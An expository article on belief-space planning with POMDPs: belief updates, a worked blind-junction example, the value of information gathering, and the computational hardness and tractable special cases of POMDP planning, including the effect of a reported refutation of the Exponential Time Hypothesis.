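# Planning under uncertainty in autonomous systems: what explicit reasoning over beliefs costs and what it buys

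## What does it mean to plan with a belief?

Planning under uncertainty is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden and the results of acting are hard to predict. Any autonomous system, meaning a machine that picks its own actions while it runs, faces this problem. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and underwater vehicles. Sensors are noisy and cannot point everywhere at once, wheels slip, and cameras cannot record what a pedestrian intends to do next. Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* describes a robot that must pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is. If the container is nearly empty, a grasp from the side may tip it over.

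In belief-space planning, a machine keeps a probability for every situation it might be in, rather than planning as though its best guess were right. It chooses actions for their effects on those probabilities as well as on the world. For example, a car at a junction without traffic lights might slow down at first to see what other road users mean to do. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* that this delay can get the car through sooner overall. Exact belief-space planning takes so much computation that practical planners only approximate it, so the case for it depends on how much of the benefit remains after approximation.

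### The model

A state is a full description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, including what the sensors cannot see. For a car, the state might include the position and speed of the car and of nearby road users, and where each is heading. At every step the system takes an action, the state changes, and the system receives a reward, a number for how good or bad that step was. Fuel use, delays and accidents count as negative rewards. The horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

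If the system can always see the state, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. An MDP can represent uncertainty about what an action will do, but it assumes that the system knows its current state.

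A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, does not assume that the agent can observe the state directly. It adds a set $\Omega$ of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The tuple becomes $\langle S, A, T, R, \Omega, O \rangle$. Lauri and colleagues list nine parts instead of six because they include the horizon, the starting belief $b_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

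The model comes from control theory and operations research. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, set out the general problem for a finite set of states. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with machine maintenance, where a controller sees outputs that are only probabilistically related to the machine's internal condition. They proved that, with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and they outlined an algorithm that uses this shape. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought the theory to artificial intelligence, with a robot lost in an office building as their opening example. Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically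 Compliant Agents*, still describe POMDPs as the standard model for decisions under uncertainty in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

### Keeping the belief up to date

In an MDP a policy, the rule that picks actions, can simply look up the current state. A POMDP policy has no state to look up. Reacting to the latest observation alone does badly, because a robot would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs memory, and the most useful form of memory turns out to be a belief: a probability distribution over the possible states, given all actions and observations so far. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the belief assigns to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$:

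$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum predicts the probability of $s'$ by adding up, over every state the system might have been in, the chance that it was there and moved to $s'$. The factor $O(o \mid s', a)$ then weights that prediction by how likely the sensor is to return $o$ when action $a$ leads to $s'$. The denominator is the overall probability of observing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

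Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells. The robot can recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. It is equally likely to be in any of those three when it tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It doesn't see the goal, so its belief over the four cells changes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second eastward move with no goal in sight, the belief becomes (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot is now probably in the easternmost cell, and the only observation supporting this is that it didn't see the goal after either move.

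The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the system has computed it correctly, no further detail about past actions or observations would help it choose better. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. This belief MDP is fully observable, because the system always has access to its own belief.

Coarser summaries lose information. The most probable state alone doesn't include its probability, which a system needs to decide whether to stop and ask for directions. Some planners label facts true, false or unknown, which is better, but Kaelbling and colleagues object that such labels have no gradations. Someone fairly sure of a lock's combination may sensibly try it before looking it up, but the label "unknown" doesn't distinguish that person from someone who has no idea what the combination is.

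### Choosing an action from a belief

The value of a belief is the total reward the system can expect from there onward under a given policy. For the best possible policy, the value with $t$ decisions left satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\,R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b')\,\Big]$$

$R(b,a)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$, averaged over the states weighted by their probability under $b$. The sum is the expected future value. To compute it, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible observation by the value of the resulting belief $b'$ with one fewer decision left, then adds the products. The planner adds the immediate reward and the future value for each action and picks the action with the largest total. When only one decision remains, there is no future term, so the best action is the one with the highest average immediate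 reward.

The sum over observations is most of what makes the method distinctive. It gives the planner a different continuation for each possible observation, and the planner evaluates these continuations in advance. The sum also accounts for most of the difficulty of solving the equation, since every observation leads to further choices.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that making the reward depend on the belief seems to reward a system for merely believing that things are going well. They answer that the belief comes from correct models of the world and the sensors, so its probabilities are the true ones and the reward averaged over the belief is the true expected reward. This answer is sound, but it depends heavily on those models being correct.

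### A vehicle at a blind junction

Suppose a vehicle waits at a junction it cannot see into. The junction is clear with probability 0.8 and otherwise occupied, and its state does not change while the vehicle waits. Going gives a reward of +10 if the junction is clear and −100 if it is occupied. Taking a detour gives 0. Either action ends the episode. The vehicle can also look, which gives a reward of −1 and a reading that is correct 85% of the time, or wait, which gives −0.5 and no information. Rewards are not discounted.

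Going at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. In general, going is worth 10 − 110*p*, where *p* is the probability that the junction is occupied, so it is better than the detour only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Here *p* is 20%, so if the vehicle had to decide immediately, it should take the detour.

If the vehicle looks once, it can get a "clear" reading in two ways. Either the junction is clear and the sensor is right, with probability 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, or the junction is occupied and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a total of 0.71. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the junction is occupied after a "clear" reading is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, down from 20%. This is under the 9% line, and going is now worth 5.35. An "occupied" reading, which has probability 0.29, raises the probability that the junction is occupied to 59%, and the vehicle takes the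 detour. Looking once and going only on "clear" is worth 0.71 × 5.35 − 1 = 2.8, with a 3% chance of a collision.

After a "clear" reading, it is worth looking again. If the second reading is also "clear", which happens 82% of the time, the chance of an occupied junction falls to 0.8% and going is worth 9.15. After subtracting 1 for the second look, the expected value of looking again is 0.82 × 9.15 − 1, or about 6.51, compared with 5.35 for going straight away. The full policy, which requires two "clear" readings and gives up at the first "occupied", has an expected value of 3.62 and a 0.45% chance of a collision.

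When a "clear" and an "occupied" reading follow each other, they cancel exactly, and the believed probability that the junction is occupied returns to the original 20%. A vehicle that gives up at that point abandons a junction that is probably clear. Under the best policy, the vehicle keeps looking until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two.

| Policy | Value | Chance of a collision | Chance of going | Looks on average |
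|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | −12 | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| Take the detour at once | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Look once, go on "clear" | 2.8 | 3% | 71% | 1 |
| Go after two "clear" readings, detour at the first "occupied" | 3.62 | 0.45% | 58% | 1.7 |
| Look until one reading leads by two | 4.47 | 0.60% | 78% | 2.7 |

The payoffs and the sensor come from a well-known teaching problem in which an agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and can listen first. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for that problem and found the same rule, which is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. The tiger problem starts from even odds and offers no detour, so the two problems didn't have to share an optimal rule, but this rule is optimal for both.

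The value also rises with the planning horizon. A planner allowed one decision takes the detour, for a value of 0. With two decisions it can look and then act, for 2.8. With three it finds the policy worth 3.62. The value is 4.04 with four decisions and 4.25 with five, and it approaches 4.47 as the horizon grows. A planner with a one-step horizon never looks at the junction, because looking lowers its reward in that step and can only help later decisions.

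The best policy is also slightly more likely to end in a collision than the second-best, 0.60% against 0.45%. The penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a successful crossing, so the extra crossings outweigh the extra risk. A designer who finds 0.60% too high can raise the penalty, or can set a separate limit on the probability of failure, which requires different methods.

The sensor model is a more serious worry. The observation function makes each reading depend only on the state and the action, so the calculation treats errors on successive looks as independent. If a parked van hides the same car every time, a second look repeats the first reading, whether or not it was correct. The vehicle that waits for two "clear" readings then still has a 3% chance of collision, more than six times the calculated 0.45%, and the policy is worth about 2.1. The POMDP can represent this, but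 only if the modeller thinks to include the van in the state, so that the vehicle's belief covers blind spots as well as cars. A planner that uses a wrong model will gather useless evidence and become more confident because of it.

### Information gathering

Looking at the junction is an example of information gathering, which means taking an action for what it will reveal, despite its penalty. Looking changes only the vehicle's belief, and that change has value only because it can affect what the vehicle does next. If the vehicle were going to take the detour whatever the reading was, looking would be a waste. Waiting also leaves the world unchanged and carries half the penalty, but it is worthless here because the belief stays at 20%.

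Gathering information is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for gathering it, and a poor sensor can reduce the benefit below that level. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening in the tiger problem from 85% to 65%, the optimal policy kept listening until the tiger had been heard five more times on one side than the other. At the junction, the same change gives every policy that starts with a look a value below zero, so the vehicle should take the detour straight away.

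The example is artificial because it has a separate action for looking. The POMDP framework does not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and most real actions do some of both. Kurniawati describes a robot that crosses a grid without satellite positioning and can get a fix on its location only in the cells near two beacons. A route past a beacon may take extra moves and still be worthwhile if it keeps the robot out of cells that would damage it. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a case closer to the junction, in which a vehicle approaches an object that may have a pedestrian behind it. The observation consists of a flag for whether a pedestrian is visible, a measured position and a flag for collision. The actions are limited to forward and sideways acceleration, so the vehicle can improve its view only by changing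 how it drives.

The Bellman equation assigns no value to knowledge for its own sake, which can lead to behaviour the designer did not want. Christoffersen and colleagues imagine a household robot that helps a person leave home with their keys and umbrella. If other observations already predict when the umbrella is needed, the robot earns no extra reward by asking, and a policy trained on that reward may never find the person. Christoffersen and colleagues prefer to write some rules directly about the belief, for instance that the robot should be confident the person has everything before they leave.

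### Tracking a belief is not the same as planning with it

A POMDP controller has a state estimator, which performs the Bayes update, and a policy, which turns the resulting belief into an action. A great many robots combine a very good estimator with a policy that ignores nearly everything the estimator produces. Brooks (2007) observed in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* that the dominant approach to robot localisation maintained a full probability distribution over positions, but control algorithms often assumed that a single state, such as the distribution's peak, was correct. Brooks warned that this could cause serious control errors when uncertainty was significant.

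Current software shows this division. Nav2 is a navigation package for robots that run on the ROS 2 middleware. According to its *Navigation Concepts*, it comes with a localiser based on a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of particles, each one a sampled state. The planner's general task, though, is to compute a path "from the current pose to a goal pose" (a pose is a position and a heading). The map it searches can mark cells as unknown, but the path starts from one point. ROS's *Beluga AMCL* documentation describes a compatible replacement for Nav2's localiser that publishes its particles and an estimate of their spread for other programs to use. However, it uses only the mean pose to compute the link between the map and the robot's own motion estimate, which Nav2 requires every localiser to supply.

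A robot can plan from the average of its belief well enough when the belief has one narrow peak, but the average can mislead when there are two. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging these positions would place it between the two floors, where it is very unlikely to be.

Suppose three vehicles reach the junction with the same belief, 80% clear and 20% occupied. The first acts on the most likely state, "clear", so it goes, with an expected score of −12 and a one-in-five chance of a crash. The second weighs both states but assumes it will learn nothing more, so it takes the detour and scores 0. The third does the full calculation, which also accounts for what it may learn, and its expected score is 4.47. A better estimator would not help the first vehicle, because it already tracks its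 belief perfectly but ignores the 20% chance of "occupied" when choosing what to do.

Planning with the belief has also helped on real machines. Brooks ran a POMDP planner on a mobile robot in a difficult navigation task and found its behaviour significantly more robust than that of a heuristic planner that considered only the most likely states and outcomes. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) used vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as the estimator and paired them with a planner that could choose information-gathering actions. The combination completed more tasks than systems that did not handle uncertainty explicitly or had no efficient way to plan for new information.

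Fewer robots plan with beliefs than track them, largely for practical reasons. Christoffersen and colleagues note that an online belief-space planner has to estimate a full model of its environment from raw sensor data, then replan repeatedly with little delay. They instead do the belief-space planning beforehand in a simulator and train a policy to imitate the plans. In their tests, the policy had no explicit belief estimator but still learned to delay an irreversible action until it had the necessary information.

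## Why does planning with beliefs cost so much?

The Bellman equation for a POMDP has the same form as the one for an MDP, with beliefs in place of states, and that replacement causes most of the extra computation. An MDP has a finite list of states, so a planner can work backwards from the last step, filling in a table with the value of every state at every step. With 100 states, 9 actions and 4 steps, the table has 400 entries. Each entry compares 9 actions, and each action may lead to any of 100 next states, so the planner does about 400 × 9 × 100 = 360,000 multiplications. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$, the running time grows as $K^4$ (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, 2026).

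A POMDP planner can't consider every possible belief one by one, because probabilities vary continuously. It can round each belief to the nearest point on a grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Alternatively, it can consider only the beliefs that some sequence of actions and observations would produce. The number of these beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which is called the curse of history.

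### Counting beliefs, histories and plans

A belief over $|S|$ states has $|S|-1$ free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. The blind junction has two states, so a single number describes the belief, and a grid with steps of 0.1 has only 11 points. A robot lost on a map of ten by ten cells could be in any of 100 states. A grid over its beliefs with the same step size has $\binom{109}{10}$ points, or about 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, because there are that many ways to divide ten tenths of probability among 100 cells.

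Even this grid is coarse. The choice between going and taking the detour depends on whether the probability that the junction is occupied is above or below 9%, and a grid with steps of 0.1 has no points between 0 and 10%. Halving the steps to 0.05 increases the robot's grid to about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> points.

Many models also have far more than 100 states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot whose state consists of its location (five values), the tidiness of a laboratory (five values) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether mail is waiting. That makes 5 × 5 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 400 states, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. This growth affects MDP planners too, because the computation they need is polynomial in the number of states, not the number of facts. A grid of beliefs grows much faster, because its size is exponential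 in the number of states, which is itself exponential in the number of facts.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon, regardless of the number of states. Suppose a vehicle has three steering settings and three speed settings, which makes 9 actions, and can receive any of 100 observations. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 900, so four steps give 900<sup>4</sup>, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second and looks five seconds ahead has a horizon of 50 steps and about 5 × 10<sup>147</sup> possible histories.

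*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) compares the running times of the two methods. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $O$ observations and horizon $H$, planning on a grid of beliefs to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward takes time of the order of $(\mathrm{poly}(H)/\varepsilon)^S$, where $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is some polynomial in the horizon. Listing every history takes time of the order of $(OA)^H$ and is exact. A planner can use whichever is faster, so a problem with two states or a two-step horizon is manageable, but driving has many states and needs many steps.

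The number of possible policies grows faster still. A plan for a POMDP is a tree with one action at the root, then one for each observation that might follow, and so on. With 2 possible observations, a three-step plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of action. If there are 4 actions, that gives 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 plans. A five-step plan contains 31 choices, which gives 4<sup>31</sup> plans, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The junction has 4 actions and 2 readings, but going or taking the detour ends the episode and waiting returns no reading, which leaves about 67 billion five-step plans. The planner doesn't have to compare them one by one, because the Bellman equation lets it choose the best action for each belief separately, but it still has to evaluate the beliefs.

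### What the hardness results prove

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid both kinds of growth, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. According to Dobson and colleagues, the result holds even if the dynamics never change over time and each state always produces the same observation. Planning can therefore be hard even without sensor noise, if different states produce the same observation.

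Computing the policy in advance does not avoid the problem either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, unless PSPACE equals a class that most theorists believe is much smaller, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length, whether as a table or a program.

The 1987 theorem concerns exact optimality. Golowich and colleagues point out that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it rules out only approximations with an exponentially small error, a precision no robot needs. Later authors, among them Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), extended the hardness result to larger errors. Planning remains PSPACE-hard when the policy may fall short of the best value by a fixed constant. Dobson and colleagues credit Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk with showing that planning is also hard under relative error, where the policy must come within a given fraction of the best value.

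Madani, Hanks and Condon proved a stronger result for POMDPs with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. No algorithm can decide, for every such POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. The problem is undecidable, so even unlimited time and memory would not help. This result depends on requiring an exact answer over an infinite horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after the first 104 steps adds less than 0.1 to the total, so a planner that tolerates an error of 0.1 can stop there. An algorithm can solve the resulting finite problem in principle, but with 9 actions and 100 observations the problem has about 10<sup>307</sup> histories.

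Planning remains hard even without memory. A memoryless policy reacts only to the latest observation, so it has no beliefs or histories to store, but finding the best one is NP-hard. In *Open Problem*, Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) listed as unsolved the problem of finding even an approximately best memoryless policy that may randomise its actions. Golowich and colleagues note that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, so the resulting policy may not be worth having.

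Planning under uncertainty is also hard outside the POMDP formalism. Kurniawati cites a proof that planning a point robot's motion through three-dimensional space is PSPACE-hard when its control and localisation are uncertain. If the robot slides along obstacles it touches, the problem is hard for a larger class, NEXP, which allows exponential time.

All the statements about running time except undecidability rest on an unproven assumption. A PSPACE-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm only if PSPACE contains problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time, and nobody has proved that it does. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) explains that mathematicians still cannot even rule out an algorithm that solves SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, in time proportional to the formula's length.

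### What a worst-case result means for one robot

A hardness theorem covers an unlimited family of problems. Under the usual assumption, it implies that no single method is both correct and fast on every POMDP. It does not identify which POMDPs are slow to solve, and a warehouse robot with a fixed map faces only one problem, or a narrow range of them, which may not be among the slow ones. The problems used in the proofs can also differ greatly from a robot's. Golowich and colleagues examined the simpler of the 1987 constructions, which establishes NP-hardness, and found that its planner receives no information about the state.

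The history of the field fits this reading. Kurniawati recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states, and that the best algorithms took many hours on them. Then a point-based solver, which computes values only at a sample of beliefs, found good policies for a problem with 870 states. The theorems had not changed, but the new solver accepted approximate answers and planned only from a known starting belief.

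Because of the worst case, modeling a problem as a POMDP still does not guarantee that a planner will be both fast and accurate. A planner that does well on a hundred test scenes may be slow or badly wrong on the next, and general theory cannot rule that out. To get a guarantee, the designer has to show that the problem has some structure that the hard cases lack.

### Structure that makes planning easier

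The junction has one such structure. Opposite readings cancel, so the belief depends only on the number of "clear" readings minus the number of "occupied" readings. Twenty looks can produce 2<sup>20</sup> sequences of readings, over a million, but only 21 different beliefs. Under the best policy, the vehicle stops looking once either reading leads by two, so only five beliefs can arise.

Hsu, Lee and Rong generalised this in 2007. They asked how many sample beliefs it takes to have one close to every belief that a system can reach from its starting point. Approximate planning takes time polynomial in that number, even if the full belief space has thousands of dimensions. This helps explain why some large problems turn out to be easy, since a small set of samples may cover their reachable beliefs. The result is harder to use as a guarantee, because the number of samples needed depends on everything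 the system and its surroundings might do.

Golowich and colleagues put their condition on the sensors instead, since a designer can often improve the sensors but cannot change how the world moves. Their condition is observability. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

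Here $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Two beliefs must therefore predict observation distributions that differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much as the beliefs themselves do. A sensor that returns the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1/2$. A single look at the junction, which gives the right reading 85% of the time, has $\gamma = 0.7$.

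It isn't enough for the sensors to tell any two *states* apart. Suppose a vehicle has a blind spot on each side, and at each step its camera covers one of them at random. Any two of the four states produce different observations at least half the time. But a belief split evenly between "both occupied" and "both empty" predicts the same observations as one split evenly between "only the left" and "only the right", so $\gamma$ is 0. Golowich and colleagues proved a hardness result for problems that satisfy only the weaker, state-by-state condition.

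Under observability, mistakes in an old belief fade as new observations arrive. The planner can pretend that it knew nothing $t$ steps ago, update from there, and end up close to the true belief on average. It therefore needs only a short window of recent history, and the window grows with the logarithm of the problem size. The running time is

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. Such a bound is quasipolynomial, because its exponent grows like a logarithm. For a problem of size $n = 1000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about 10<sup>30</sup>, while $2^n$ is about 10<sup>301</sup>.

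The constants in the proof keep this from being practical. The error bound shrinks at each step by a factor of $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, shrinking it to about a third takes a window of roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, far longer than any robot's horizon. The theorem establishes how the required computation grows, and real sensors may do much better than the proof guarantees.

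### Decodability

Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that still permits quasipolynomial planning. An observation channel is $\rho$-decodable if there is a rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone that is right with probability at least $\rho$, whichever state is the true one. If $D(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the rule guesses $s$ after observation $o$, the condition is

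$$\sum_{o} O(o \mid s)\, D(s \mid o) \;\ge\; \rho \quad \text{for every state } s$$

In the example with two blind spots, the camera shows one side and the rule can guess the other at random with equal odds, so its guess is right half the time. That problem is ½-decodable although it is not observable at all. In general, if each observation is compatible with at most $m$ states, guessing uniformly among them gives $\rho = 1/m$. Every $\gamma$-observable problem is also decodable, with $\rho$ at least $\gamma^2/9$. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear programme finds the best $\rho$ and the matching rule in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

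The algorithm relies on the fact that once a guess of the state is known to be correct, the planner can discard everything earlier and compute its belief from that state and the actions and observations since. The planner cannot determine which guesses were right, but over $L \approx \log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one is right with probability $1-\delta$ or more. It therefore keeps its last $L$ actions, observations and guesses and, for each of those steps, the probability that its guess was the most recent correct one. These $L$ probabilities replace all the earlier history. The algorithm rounds them to a grid and works backwards through the resulting finite table, as an MDP planner would.

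The grid now has about $L$ dimensions instead of one for nearly every state, and $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. The running time is a polynomial in the input size multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{C_1\,A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. Unlike the algorithm for observable problems, this one works even if the effect of an old observation never fades.

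The guarantee has no practical use on a small problem. With 100 states, 9 actions, 100 observations, $\rho = 1/2$, an allowed loss of 0.1 and a horizon of 100 steps, the formula in the proof gives $L = 52$, and the bound on the size of the table exceeds 10<sup>600</sup> entries. Listing every history needs only about 10<sup>295</sup>. At 1,000 steps the bound on the table is the smaller number, roughly 10<sup>990</sup> entries against 10<sup>2954</sup> histories, but neither computation is possible at either horizon.

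### The lower bound and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better than quasipolynomial time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is a claim about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The claim is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Let $K$ be the largest of the number of states, the number of actions, the number of observations and the horizon. If ETH holds, then for a fixed constant $\gamma$, no algorithm can find near-optimal policies for all $\gamma$-observable POMDPs in time $K^{o(\log K)}$, so the exponent must grow at least as fast as $\log K$. Dobson and colleagues extended the bound to decodable problems, which include the observable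 ones.

ETH is false. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof found by its models. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, with a formal version in the proof checker Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed a month later with a simpler, self-contained 18-page proof.

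The lower bound for planning therefore rests on a false premise, though it may still be true. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT and does not by itself provide a faster planner.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 may serve as a replacement premise, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, it rules out only algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are much slower than that. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH survive under the older hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. They do not treat POMDPs, but the planning bound looks like a good candidate. A bound of the form $K^{\log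 K}$ would follow from translating a formula with $n$ variables into a planning problem of size about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, and their method accepts translations that large. If the POMDP translation fits their method, the older hypothesis would still rule out planners that run in time $K^{(\log K)^{1-\varepsilon}}$, a bound nearly as strong as the original. Until someone works through the details, this bound is a reasonable guess.

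The PSPACE-hardness, NP-hardness and undecidability results never depended on ETH, so its failure leaves them as they were.

### Does an occluded road user meet these conditions?

For example, a pedestrian may be standing behind a parked van, much like the hidden pedestrian in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*. While the van blocks the view, nobody is visible, whichever hidden position the pedestrian is in. Beliefs that place the pedestrian at opposite ends of the van therefore predict the same observations, so $\gamma$ is 0 and observability fails completely. A sharper camera in the same place would not help, but a sensor across the road might.

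Decodability still holds, but $\rho$ may be tiny. Suppose the model has 50 hidden positions, two possible intentions for each, and one state for "nobody there". These 101 states share one observation, so no guessing rule can be right more than one time in 101 for all of them. With a horizon of 100 steps and an allowed loss of 0.1, the formula for $L$ then gives about 2,600 steps, which is longer than the horizon. The algorithm therefore has to keep the entire history, and the guarantee no longer helps. A cruder model that records only whether someone is behind the van has $\rho = 1/2$, but it cannot represent how soon that person might step out. Even in this cruder model, $\rho$ shrinks with each added blind spot, and four of them, each either occupied or empty, give $\rho = 1/16$.

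The cover condition of Hsu, Lee and Rong looks more promising. While the vehicle sees nobody, there is only one observation at each step, so its belief branches only on its own actions. Once the pedestrian appears, the belief about their position narrows sharply. There may therefore be few reachable beliefs, even though each one spreads over many hidden states. They may not be few enough on a busy street, where the intentions of many road users stay uncertain after they come into view.

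A problem that fails these tests may still be easy, because each condition is sufficient for easier planning but not necessary. For example, a hidden pedestrian usually comes into view within a few seconds, but the theorems on observability and decodability don't account for this because they require every observation to be informative. Golowich and colleagues ask whether a condition on observations over several steps could replace theirs.

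The problems with the most to gain from planned information gathering tend to have the weakest guarantees. The conditions on sensors guarantee some information at every step, whatever the system does, but belief-space planning helps most when a system must act specifically to learn something, as the vehicle at the junction does by looking. If the modeller adds the last action to the state in that example, the wait action is enough to bring $\gamma$ down to 0, because it returns no reading.

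### Costs that the theory leaves out

The theorems are stated in terms of arithmetic operations on a finite model whose probabilities are already in a table. A robot's planner often has a simulator instead. Kurniawati notes that many current solvers can work this way, sampling a next state, an observation and a reward without access to the underlying probabilities. Each sample takes time, especially if the simulator has to work out contact forces or the reactions of other drivers. Checking all 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> four-step histories would take more than a week at one microsecond each and about 21 years at one millisecond each. If a vehicle has a tenth of a second to decide and its simulator takes a millisecond per step, it can run 100 simulated steps on one processor core.

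Steering and acceleration are also continuous. The 9 actions above came from allowing three settings of each. Ten settings of each give 100 actions, and the number of four-step histories rises from 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. A planner that keeps the actions continuous has to search for the best action at every belief, usually without a formula for how the value changes with the action.

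Sensor data causes the most extreme growth. A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10<sup>9864</sup> possible forms. Two simulated futures will almost never contain the same image, so a planner that gives each observation its own branch learns almost nothing about any branch from the others. The linear programme that checks decodability has a variable for every pairing of a state with an observation, so it would be too large to write down for such a camera. The Bayes update requires the probability of receiving that exact image in each possible state, which is hard even to estimate. Designers usually reduce the image to a short list of detected objects before the planner uses it, and the observation function then has to describe the detector's mistakes as well as the camera's.

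## What is lost when a planner ignores what it will learn later?

The approximations that need the least computation avoid the rapid growth in the number of histories by solving a different problem, in which the planner does not prepare a separate continuation for each observation. Some assume that later observations will not affect the plan. Others assume that the system will soon learn the state without penalty. In both cases, the planner cannot weigh the penalty for an observation against its benefit.

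### Planning as if nothing more will be learned

Certainty equivalence means planning as though the most likely state were the true one. The planner first solves the fully visible MDP. This gives $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible with the state always in view. It then chooses

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s b(s), \qquad a = \arg\max_a Q_{\text{MDP}}(\hat{s}, a)$$

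One sweep over the MDP takes about $|A||S|^2$ multiplications, or 90,000 for 100 states and 9 actions. Once the values have converged, each decision takes almost no time, because the planner only finds the largest of 100 probabilities and compares the values of the 9 actions.

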